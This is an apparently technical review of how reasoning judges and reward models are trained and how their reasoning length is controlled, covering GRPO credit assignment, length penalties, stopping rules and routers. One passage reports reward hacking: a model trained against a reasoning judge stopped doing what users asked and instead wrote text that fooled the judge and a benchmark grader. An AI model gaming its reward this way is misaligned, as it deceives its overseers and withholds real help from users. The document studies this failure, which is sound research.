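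### One group of four traces

The judges in this section all learned through a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Training starts from a case whose right verdict is known. The judge writes several traces for that case, sampling its words at random so that the traces differ. A program reads the verdict at the end of each trace, compares it with the label, and gives a reward, for example 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better the trace did than the rest of its group:

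$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token in a trace more likely if the trace has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative, then repeats this with other cases.

Take the sum from the first section, where a model correctly answers that 48 plus 37 is 85. Suppose the judge writes these four traces:

| Trace | What the judge writes | Length | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
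|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Adds the numbers and gets 85 | 100 tokens | Correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Repetitive | Gets 85, then adds the numbers three more times | 400 tokens | Correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Lucky | Never adds the numbers, says 85 looks about right | 50 tokens | Correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Harmful | Gets 85, adds again without the carry, gets 75 | 300 tokens | Incorrect | −1 | −1.73 |

The repetitive trace gets the same advantage as the brief one, so training reinforces its three needless additions along with the one that settled the verdict. This is a problem of credit assignment, or working out which parts of a trace deserve the reward. Conversely, training on the harmful trace also discourages the correct addition at its start.

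The reward discourages harmful flips, since they end in wrong verdicts. In this group, one trace with re-checking has an advantage of +0.58 and another has −1.73, so on balance training would make re-checking rarer. Needless checks become more common only if traces with them end in right verdicts more often than traces without them. If all four verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal about length.

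Many versions of GRPO also divide each trace's contribution by its length, so each token in the repetitive trace gets a quarter of the weight of each token in the brief trace. But this also reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong trace, which weakens the pressure against long wrong arguments.

### Re-checking grew in a problem-solving model

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in a model that solves mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet learned to reason at length, and rewarded it only for correct answers and proper formatting. In each trace, they found the first sentence at which a program could extract the correct answer, then counted words related to checking before and after it.

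Accuracy rose during training, and so did the number of checking words both before and after the sentence that stated the answer. The earlier checks may have helped the model find the answer, but the later ones were more likely to be redundant. Among traces for the same problem, successful ones also repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones, an association that would lead GRPO to reward repetition.

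The comparison has a weakness, because a model that reaches the right answer early has more opportunity to repeat it than one that keeps changing its answer until the end. The repetition may be a sign of a stable answer rather than a habit that training needs to remove. Some checks after the first correct answer may also have kept the model from switching to a wrong one.

Reinforcement learning can also shorten reasoning. When Wei and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, average thinking length fell to between 91% and 98% of its original value. Some of the growth in the base model's reasoning length was therefore probably due to the model learning to reason.

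### Right verdicts from bad arguments

Lucky traces like the one in the example are a bigger problem for judges than for solvers. A solver with a bad argument will rarely arrive at 85 by chance, but a judge with a bad argument will choose correctly between two verdicts about half the time. When a case is too hard for the judge, all its traces may contain bad arguments, and training will still reward about half of them.

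Random luck mostly cancels out over many cases, but the advantage of a bad argument that favours the more common label does not. If 80% of the answers in the training set are correct, "this looks about right" earns a reward on 80% of the cases that the judge can't work out, so training makes the judge use it more often. Including equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers removes this particular advantage.

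There is little direct evidence of how often trained judges learn bad arguments. The closest comes from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the judge DeepSeek-GRM. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers collected example critiques and kept those that led to correct scores. When the model kept getting a case wrong, they sometimes told it which response was best. The resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A filter that checks only the verdict lets a weak critique through whether the model was told the answer or guessed it.

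A more detailed reward is harder to earn by luck. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to score two responses from 1 to 10. The judge receives 2 points for ranking them correctly, up to 1 more for scores close to the labels, and 0.2 for a gap between the scores at least as wide as the labelled one. Without the two extra rewards, the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. The last reward may encourage the judge to exaggerate the gap, because the judge still receives it when the gap is too wide but not when it is too narrow.

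### Did the judges' traces grow?

The scores of the judges trained in 2025 are out of date, but their training records are still useful. Reasoning traces in *JudgeLRM* grew longer during training, and the 7-billion-parameter judge wrote more than the 3-billion-parameter one. Both started from Qwen2.5 models without a reasoning mode.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two starting points for reinforcement learning with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When reinforcement learning began directly, the model's reasoning traces grew steadily, and the reward dropped sharply near the end. When the model first learned from stronger models' reasoning traces, its own traces shortened and then grew again, while the reward rose smoothly. This fits the results for solvers, where growth was clearest in a model that was still learning to reason.

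A judge trained only on verdicts does not necessarily write longer and longer traces as training continues. In *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), most pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens per trace, and the pointwise judge settled at 300 to 400. Wei and colleagues' solvers wrote far longer traces, averaging over 10,000 tokens.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that after training, 63% of its 32-billion-parameter judge's responses contained words associated with self-checking, compared with 53% for the model it started from. The trained judge also compared the two responses it was judging more often and broke the problem into parts less often. The published examples include several changes of mind within one trace, some of which seem useful.

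### Were longer traces more accurate?

Most tests found that these judges were more accurate when they could reason for longer. *RM-R1* trained a separate judge for each of five budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy on three benchmarks rose with the budget. Each judge was trained and tested with the same limit, so none was cut off because it had learned to write longer traces. The result shows that training for a longer budget improves accuracy, but not that an existing judge improves when it gets more tokens.

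*Reward Reasoning Model* tests the second claim. Its judges, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all became more accurate on RewardBench as the limit on their reasoning rose. Some of this gain could come from fewer traces being cut off, because the judges had learned to decide only after finishing their comparison.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B judges on traces that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote at low, medium or high reasoning effort. They measured the judges' agreement with the larger model's scores on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

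| Effort | Average trace | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

The first 157 extra tokens raised agreement by 6.1 points, and the next 781 raised it by 3.4. The test does not reach the lengths at which solvers in other studies began to lose accuracy. The larger model produced its reference scores at high effort, so some of the advantage may come from imitating that effort more closely.

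*JudgeLRM* is the exception. It reports that the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 score on human-labelled comparisons fell from 75.1 to 71.3 when a small reward was added for traces over 120 tokens. The judge's overall agreement with the human labels stayed at exactly 78.3%, so the F1 score fell because the errors were spread differently across wins, losses and ties. Performance on ties, the rarest of the three, may have fallen most. We also can't learn much about long reasoning from a threshold as low as 120 tokens.

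DeepSeek-GRM instead uses extra computation to write many separate critiques and add up their scores. In the *J1* paper's comparison, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, rose from 59.8% to 63.2% with 32 critiques and a second model to guide the vote.

None of these results shows how many right verdicts the longer reasoning lost on the way.

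### Reasoning or judging data?

A trained judge has seen thousands of labelled comparisons, so it may outperform an untrained one even if its reasoning contributes nothing. To test whether the reasoning helps, researchers can train a second judge on the same data to answer immediately. The table below gives the results of three such tests.

| Judge | Test | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
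| RM-R1, 32B | RewardBench | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RM-Bench | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RMB | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B | RewardBench | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | RewardBench | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues, 8B | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b's choice | 90.0 | 94.8 |

Reasoning helped in every row, but most of the gain on RewardBench came from the training data. The model behind RM-R1 scored 85.8 there before training. Training it to answer immediately added 5.1 points, and the full method added 5.6. Reasoning made a larger difference on the other two benchmarks. The reasoning version was also trained on traces from stronger models, but these can't explain its whole advantage. A judge trained first on the traces and then to answer immediately averaged 77.8 over the three benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for answer-only training without the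 traces and 81.2 for the full method.

In Liu, Yu and colleagues' pairwise test, the training data and the reasoning seem to have contributed separately. Training raised the score by about 10 points both with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised it by about 5 points both before and after training. For their pointwise judges, however, the gap between the two modes was much smaller after training. The researchers also found that the reinforcement learning stage mainly taught the judge to finish its output properly. The share of malformed outputs, such as those where the judge never stopped writing, fell from 5–10% before that stage to less than 1% afterwards. An improvement from reinforcement learning can therefore reflect better formatting instead of better arguments.

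Reasoning did not help in every category. The next table shows the difference in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, between the Reward Reasoning Model and its answer-only counterpart.

| Size | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +1.7 | +0.7 | −4.8 | +10.5 |
| 32B | −1.4 | −4.0 | +1.2 | +7.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from mathematics and code. On difficult chat, reasoning barely helped the 7-billion-parameter judge and made the larger one worse, although it had raised an untrained Qwen3-4B judge's accuracy by 19 points. Perhaps the answer-only judge had learned from the labels what the untrained judge could find only by reasoning. This evidence suggests that training a judge to reason does not remove the losses that appear when a general-purpose model judges with its reasoning mode on.

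*J1* and *JudgeLRM* provide less evidence on this question. J1 did better than an earlier judge trained on the same pairs, but that judge also reasoned, so the comparison is between two training methods. JudgeLRM's 7-billion-parameter judge reached 78.3% agreement with human labels, against 73.6% for a judge given supervised training on the same data. That difference combines the effects of reasoning and the training method.

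### What wrong verdicts teach the model in training

Once a trained judge serves as a reward model, its verdicts determine which answers another model learns to give. Suppose that model writes four answers to a question, of which A and B are right and C and D are wrong, and the judge gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the others. The advantages are:

| Judge's verdicts | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
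|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Falsely rejects B | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Falsely accepts C | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A false acceptance reinforces a wrong answer exactly as much as the right ones. A false rejection withholds the reward that B deserved and, worse, puts B below the group's average, which makes the model less likely to give that right answer again. Elasky and colleagues argue that false rejections only withhold a reward, but this understates the harm when rewards are relative to a group.

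Scattered errors need not ruin the training. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the gap is 85 points. If longer reasoning makes it accept only 90% of right answers, the gap shrinks to 80 points and the model being trained learns more slowly. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the same judge always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer. That kind now gets a higher average reward than right answers do, and once the model happens to produce it, training will make it common. The judge's accuracy on a benchmark would hardly reveal the weakness, because such answers were rare when the benchmark was made.

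### A reasoning judge as the training signal

Liu, Yu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. They then used the trained judges to reward three other models, which were trained on open-ended requests for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge separately scored those models' responses throughout their training.

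When trained by judges that did not reason, all three models eventually earned nearly the top score from their judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model learns to satisfy the reward without doing the task well. Larger judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Giving the judge a list of criteria for each request did not prevent it either, and neither did penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point.

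The gold-standard scores kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which counts as success by the usual measure. The scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, and then quickly.

But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring model had stopped doing what users asked and was instead writing text to make the judge mistake a poor response for a proper one. The same approach appeared in more than 100 outputs they inspected. It fooled the gold-standard judge even after they rewrote the judge's prompt to warn against it. It also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 89.6% on creative writing there, ahead of several far more capable models.

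The paper accurately describes reasoning judges as more effective under the gold standard, but higher gold-standard scores do not necessarily mean real improvement. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's own traces, so they probably inherited its weaknesses, and a model that learned to exploit a reasoning judge could exploit the gold-standard judge too. Models trained against judges that had learned by reinforcement learning alone, without those traces, failed in the usual way: they scored high with the training judge and low with the gold standard. The slower rise in gold-standard scores in the earlier steps may have included real improvement, but the scores cannot separate it from exploitation.

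Agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on agreement and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet only the models trained by the reasoning judge kept their gold-standard scores. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained without the larger model's traces scored 85.1, and the models it trained did not keep their gold-standard scores either.

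Judges that reasoned less were easier to exploit. Models trained with the 43-token judge reached high rewards sooner than those trained with the 200-token judge but scored worse under the gold standard, and neither judge worked as well as the one that wrote 982 tokens. A developer who shortens a reward model's reasoning to save money could therefore harm training more than a benchmark would suggest. The savings could be large, since hosting the reasoning judges took as many computers as training the model itself.

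These findings also cast doubt on some earlier positive results. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, a Qwen2.5 model's score on an earlier version of Arena-Hard rose from 18.3 to 55.4 after training on the judge's preferences. Another model judge assigns that score, so some of the gain may not be real. A separate experiment in the paper provides better evidence, since training with the judge's rewards steadily improved a model's accuracy on science questions with definite answers.

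### Penalties for length

The simplest way to discourage needless reasoning is to subtract a small amount from the reward for every extra token. In group-relative training, however, a small penalty can have a large effect. If four traces all reach the right verdict and earn 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 after the penalty, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. On easy cases, where every verdict is right, training therefore rewards only shorter reasoning.

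That is where most waste occurs, so it makes sense to apply the pressure there. But the pressure also favours the lucky trace in the example, which skipped the addition and was the shortest. A judge could learn to guess on easy cases and then keep guessing on harder ones.

In Wei and colleagues' tests on solvers, a length penalty shortened traces in only one of the three models compared with ordinary GRPO, and made them slightly longer in the other two. Accuracy fell by 1.0 and 0.6 points in the two smaller models and rose by 0.5 in the largest. A stronger penalty might have shortened the traces more, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

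Dynamic rollout editing penalizes only what comes after the answer. When a trace contains the correct answer, the method finds the first point at which the model can state it and stop. It cuts the trace there, has the model write a new ending, and checks that the answer is still correct. The edited trace scores 1, an unedited correct trace scores 0, and a wrong trace scores −1. When the method penalizes the longer version, it ignores the part that both versions share, to protect the useful reasoning.

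After training, the three models used 72% to 78% as many thinking tokens as before. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 points in the two smaller models and fell by 1.0 point in the largest, a smaller drop than with ordinary GRPO. Token use fell most in mathematics, the subject of all the training problems, and less in code.

Applying this to judges would need a stricter test of when the verdict is settled, because cutting a trace at the first right verdict could teach the judge to stop at a lucky guess. The software could instead cut the trace only where several fresh attempts from the same point all give the right verdict, but this would require more computation for every trace.

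### Rewards for consistency

In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues tried a reward that a pairwise judge earns only if it picks the better response in both orderings of the pair. A judge that always picks the first response would never earn this reward, though it would earn the ordinary reward for a single correct verdict half the time. A judge that guesses at random would earn the stricter reward a quarter of the time.

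The reward reduced how often the 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict when the two responses were swapped, from 36.8% to 28.7% of PPE Correctness pairs. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Including both orders in the training data without the reward had not changed the number of verdicts that depended on the order.

The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, calculated by subtraction, also rose, though, from about 24% to 27%. Accuracy fell slightly in each order, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other. The judge became more consistent on pairs where its verdict had depended on the order, but many of its verdicts on those pairs were wrong. Anyone who treats a change of verdict as a warning sign will therefore miss some errors that they would have caught before.

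A pointwise judge avoids the order problem because it scores each response separately. J1's pointwise version ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%, while the pairwise judge was correct in both orders on 43.9%. If ties and changed verdicts both count as half right, the two judges score almost the same, at 58.5% and 58.3%.

### Credit for individual steps

A reward for each step would address the credit problem directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces this problem to rewards that arrive only at the end of a response. With step-level rewards, the training goal becomes the sum of the rewards for all the steps, so if every acceptable step earns a reward, a judge can raise its total by splitting one check into five or by repeating checks it has already passed. Poorly designed step rewards could therefore encourage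 overthinking.

One way round this is to pay for progress. Let $S_k$ be the probability that the judge's provisional verdict is right after step $k$, and let the reward for that step be the change it brings about:

$$R_k = S_k - S_{k-1}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k = S_K - S_0$$

The total depends only on where the judge starts and finishes, so extra steps cannot inflate it. A needless check adds nothing, and a step that leads the judge away from a right verdict loses points equal to the harm it does. Raising a false doubt would lose points and resolving it would regain them, so the judge would gain nothing by inventing doubts in order to dismiss them.

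$S_k$ is hard to measure. The software would have to stop the trace after every step and ask for a verdict several times, and a forced verdict can repeat the last thing the judge wrote. If another model scores the steps instead, the judge in training may learn to exploit that model. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), which extends reasoning reward models to systems that act over many steps, warns that numerical step scores can be exploited in this way. It adds that written critiques, unlike numerical scores, can show a model how to correct faulty logic.

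## Limiting, stopping or skipping the judge's reasoning

A developer can limit a judge's reasoning in four main ways, which differ in what they decide and when.

| Control | When it acts | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Before any case arrives | The longest trace the judge may write |
| Stopping rule | While the judge is reasoning | Whether to accept the current provisional verdict |
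| Router | When a case arrives | Whether the judge should reason about it at all |
| Training for brevity | Before deployment | How much the judge writes by habit |

A control can halve the tokens a judge uses without correcting any of its wrong verdicts. The evidence on routers and brief training comes from judges and rerankers, while most of the evidence on caps and stopping rules comes from models that solve problems.

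### Fixed caps

A cap is the only one of the four controls that guarantees a maximum number of reasoning tokens. With a cap of 2,000 tokens per case, a judge cannot use more than 2 million on 1,000 cases. But a cap cuts off useful reasoning as well as harmful reasoning. A cap of 100 tokens would have ended the trace in the 48 plus 37 example before the judge invented a carrying error, but on a long proof it would also end the trace before the judge reached the faulty step.

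Accuracy rose with the token limit for the trained judges *RM-R1* and *Reward Reasoning Model*, so a tight cap would have led to more wrong verdicts. A loose cap is easier to justify because it mainly affects reasoning traces that might otherwise never finish.

### Stopping when the verdict settles

A stopping rule ends a trace when more reasoning seems unlikely to change the result. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) tests a simple version on models that solve problems. After each sentence of reasoning, the software closes the trace and prompts the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after $k$ sentences in a row, that answer becomes final.

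The rule depends on answers settling early. Liu and Wang replayed finished traces from a 32-billion-parameter model to find the point after which the answer never changed. On short factual questions, this was usually near the start. On grade-school and competition mathematics, it was most often about 80% of the way through, and on the hardest science and contest problems, about 90%. Finding this point requires the finished trace, so a rule that runs during the trace cannot distinguish a settled answer from one the model is about to change.

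An invented pairwise case shows the difficulty. A user asks for a function that returns the median of a list. Response A is correct. Response B is better documented but gives the wrong result for even-length lists, so the right verdict is A. The table shows a judge's provisional verdict after each sentence of two possible traces.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
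| Trace that ends wrong | B | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Trace that ends right | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | A |

In the upper trace, the judge tests both functions early and finds B's error, but later decides that the documentation matters more. With $k = 3$, the rule stops the judge after the fourth sentence with the right verdict, which prevents a harmful flip and saves half the trace. In the lower trace, the judge discusses the documentation for four sentences before it tests a list of even length. The rule stops it after the third sentence with a stable but wrong verdict, which prevents a helpful flip.

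No value of $k$ gets both traces right. Any value up to 4 gets the lower trace wrong, and any higher value lets both traces run to the end, which gets the upper one wrong.

Agreement is also weaker evidence for a judge than for a solver. A guessing solver will rarely produce the same wrong number three times, but a judge that picked one of two verdicts at random at each of eight checks would still give the same verdict three times in a row in 73% of traces.

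Liu and Wang compared this rule with three alternatives: stating a token budget in the prompt, making the model more likely to write the marker that ends its reasoning, and training a small network to stop the reasoning based on the model's internal activations. The table shows the results for the same 32-billion-parameter model used as a solver.

| Method | Factual questions: accuracy | Tokens saved | MATH-500: accuracy | Tokens saved | GPQA: accuracy | Tokens saved |
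|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 35.0% | – | 91.0% | – | 33.3% | – |
| Budget in the prompt | 37.2% | 42% | 88.0% | 34% | 27.3% | 41% |
| Answers agree | 38.4% | 37% | 55.0% | 75% | 14.1% | 77% |
| End marker more likely | 38.2% | 18% | 68.0% | 51% | 24.2% | 53% |
| Trained network | 38.0% | 48% | 90.0% | 17% | 30.3% | 18% |

On factual questions, every method saved tokens and slightly raised accuracy. On competition mathematics, the agreement rule lowered accuracy by 23 to 39 points across the five models tested. The abstract's claim of "little or no accuracy drop" fits the trained network much better than the agreement rule. The prompted budget is only a request, and on grade-school problems this model used slightly more tokens with the budget than without it.

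The trained network saves tokens, but it is not directly trained to preserve right answers. Its training labels mark the point where the model first reaches its final answer and keeps it, whether or not that answer is right. For the upper trace in the example, the labels would train the network to stop at the sixth sentence, just after the judge has switched to the wrong verdict.

### Stopping when uncertainty settles

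Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid writing out a trial answer. After each paragraph of reasoning, their method appends the end-of-thinking marker to a copy of the trace and looks at the probabilities $p_i$ of each possible next token. It summarises them as an entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. The method then keeps a running mean $M$ and variance $V$ of the entropy:

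$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(H-M)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, these mostly reflect the last five paragraphs. The method makes a small correction for the starting values, then stops the trace when $V$ falls below a chosen threshold. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token.

On MATH-500 and a 2025 mathematics contest, this method saved 12% to 22% of tokens without lowering accuracy. The baseline was a fixed cap, so the saving comes from using fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. A small model can also monitor a larger one and decide when to stop it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did this for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a local 4-billion-parameter model did it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its reasoning but not its probabilities.

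The method worked poorly on problems that the models could not solve. On these problems, the entropy often never settled, so the models used the whole budget. Wang and colleagues therefore report results on the science benchmark GPQA only for problems that the model eventually solved, which nobody could identify in advance.

Two later papers address such cases. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold for giving up when neither the current answer nor a later one is likely to be right. It also points out that adaptive stopping still requires choosing a threshold instead of a budget, and proposes setting the threshold from an acceptable error rate. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) considers rules that either commit to the current answer or pass the case to a fallback. For a judge, the fallback could be a stronger model or a person.

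In pairwise judging, entropy is the same whether the judge gives A or B a 95% chance. If the judge switches from one to the other between two checks, the method misses the change. Entropy also stays steady when a judge remains undecided at 50%, so the method would stop it without a real verdict. A developer who uses entropy to stop a judge should therefore also track the probability of A.

### How much accuracy could stopping recover?

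Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated an upper limit for stopping rules by replaying finished mathematics traces and using the correct answers to stop each one at its best checkpoint. They compared this perfect rule with practical ones, adding 48 tokens to the count for each answer they had to request to apply a rule.

| Rule | 1.5B model: accuracy | Tokens | 7B model: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
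| Full reasoning | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Perfect stopping | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Alarm for expected losses | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Vote among checkpoints | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

Perfect stopping raised accuracy by only 1.8 points on the smaller model's 110 traces and 2.5 points on the larger model's 80, a gain of two traces in each case. The 39% saving in tokens is much larger, but it also depends on knowing the right answers.

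None of the practical rules raised accuracy while using fewer tokens, across 44 configurations for the smaller model and 21 for the larger. Among the rules that saved tokens on the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 45.5 points. The smallest loss is a single trace, so these results do not rule out saving tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but they are evidence against stopping as a way to make solvers more accurate.

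A literature search found no test of a stopping rule on judges. Such a rule could help judges more than these solvers if judges lost right verdicts more often, but it would also have to distinguish harmful flips (right to wrong) from helpful ones (wrong to right). Suppose that, halfway through 1,000 traces, a judge has 60 right verdicts it will later lose and 45 wrong ones it will later correct. Stopping every trace there would gain 15 right verdicts, or 1.5 points. A rule that stopped half of the traces heading for harmful flips and a tenth of those heading for helpful ones would gain about 2.6 points. If it stopped half of both, it would gain less than one point.

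Phi-4-mini might benefit from early stopping under the strict persona, which lowered its accuracy far more when it reasoned than when it answered in one word. Checking a judge's answer partway through its reasoning also takes less compute than checking a solver's, because a provisional verdict can be a single token instead of 48. But a replay on judges would have to use practical stopping rules, because perfect stopping would count verdicts that were right early by luck and so overstate the gain.

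### Deciding beforehand whether to reason

A router sends some cases to a judge that reasons and the rest to one that answers at once or after a brief explanation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* uses a small network called RACER as its router. The researchers trained it on 40,000 labelled pairs that a judge had decided in both modes. Half of the pairs came from mathematics and code.

RACER aims for the most right verdicts within an average token budget, even if future cases differ from the training cases:

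$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[c] \le C$$

Here $\pi$ is the router's policy, $r$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is token use relative to one non-reasoning verdict. $C$ is the budget, and $\tilde\rho$ is any mix of cases within a set distance of the training mix.

Training repeats three steps:

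1. The algorithm reweights the training cases to imitate an unfavourable shift. When it estimates accuracy, it gives more weight to cases that the current policy gets wrong. When it estimates cost, it gives more weight to expensive cases. At the setting used in the main tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one.
2. It updates the policy to maximise reweighted accuracy minus reweighted cost, with each unit of cost multiplied by a price $\lambda$. A small extra term keeps the policy from becoming too rigid.
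3. It raises the price if the policy is over budget and lowers it if there is money to spare.

Suppose the judge should reason only when doing so raises the chance of a right verdict by more than 2 percentage points per extra unit used. For a mathematics pair, reasoning uses 5 extra units and raises the chance from 70% to 90%. That gain of 20 points exceeds the required 10, so the judge should reason. For a chat pair, reasoning uses 4 extra units and raises the chance from 95% to 96%. That gain of 1 point is below the required 8, so the judge should skip it. If a tighter budget raised the requirement to 5 points per unit, the judge would skip reasoning on both pairs.

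On new cases from the training sources, RACER matched the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the tokens. The table compares RACER with three existing routers on the three benchmarks outside the training data. Each entry gives accuracy and average cost per case, under a budget of 4 units.

| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 72.2% at 3.6 units | 71.6% at 3.4 units | 69.4% at 3.8 units | 71.3% at 2.6 units |
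| 4B | 85.8% at 3.4 units | 84.3% at 2.7 units | 84.7% at 3.4 units | 84.1% at 2.5 units |
| 8B | 90.0% at 3.9 units | 88.9% at 3.4 units | 88.2% at 4.1 units | 86.8% at 2.6 units |

RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best alternative, but it usually spent more, so better choices may not explain the whole difference. The researchers switched off its cost reweighting in the benchmark tests. In a separate experiment, the reweighting kept spending within the budget when new cases cost more than the training cases, but it lowered accuracy.

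Asking the judge whether it needed to reason saved almost nothing, because Qwen3 judges answered yes in more than 99% of cases. Reasoning on nearly every case, the smallest judge scored 78.3% and used 19 units per case, compared with 72.2% and 3.6 units under RACER. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 86.5% with 6.25 units when it reasoned on nearly every case, and 85.8% with 3.4 units under RACER. If the two tests cover the same cases, as they appear to, RACER nearly halved the units the larger judge used and lowered its accuracy by less than a point, but it lowered the smallest judge's accuracy by about six points.

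Training the router also takes compute. Judging 40,000 pairs in both modes would take about 290,000 units at the 4-billion-parameter judge's rates, and the router then saves about 2.9 units per case. It would need to handle roughly 100,000 cases to make up for its training, not counting the cost of the labels. The paper does not compare RACER with a rule that turns reasoning on for mathematics and code and off for everything else. That rule would take almost no compute to set up and might achieve much of the same saving.

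### Training a judge to reason briefly

Zhan and colleagues developed ThinMQM, a method that trains translation judges to replace their long traces with a short, fixed procedure. Professional annotators had marked the errors in a set of translations, and a program turned the marks for each translation into a brief synthetic trace that lists the faulty words, rates each error's severity, and adds up the penalties. The team trained the judges on 11,960 of these examples, split evenly between English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation.

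The trained judges used about 35 times fewer thinking tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, the time needed for 1,000 translations fell from 12 minutes to 40 seconds. Agreement with human rankings also improved, on an average score that covers both whole translation systems and single translations:

| Judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 61.1 | 69.8 | +8.7 |
| 8B | 64.9 | 70.8 | +5.9 |
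| 32B | 68.3 | 72.2 | +3.9 |

The training also gave these judges thousands of expert annotations and a set procedure, and either could have raised the scores by itself. The improvement therefore doesn't show that long reasoning had been making their verdicts worse. The paper's main ablations vary the sampling settings, the language pair and the prompt wording, not the length of the training traces.

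The small judges' results suggest that most of the improvement came from training on the task, not from shortening the reasoning traces. Before training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges had identical scores for ranking single translations in all three language pairs, and these scores almost matched those of BLEU, the old word-matching metric. The judges probably scored the same because they could barely tell one translation from another and treated nearly every pair as a tie. After training, the 7-billion-parameter judge improved on two of the three language pairs. Cutting its traces is unlikely to have enabled it to recognise errors it had been missing.

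*Stop Overthinking*, from May 2026, comes closer to testing brevity alone. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter reranker write 16 reasoning traces for each search query. They kept traces that were shorter than average for the query and ranked the documents at least as well as average, then trained the same model on the shortest one left for each query. About 22% of the 50,000 queries yielded a usable example. The filter used human relevance labels, but the model learned only from its own reasoning.

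After training, the reranker used 37% fewer tokens with one search engine and 34% fewer with another. Its average ranking quality hardly changed, going from 0.525 to 0.523 and from 0.642 to 0.640 on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. Its traces also contained less repetition. The share of intermediate rankings in a trace that came after the last new one fell from 21% to 13%.

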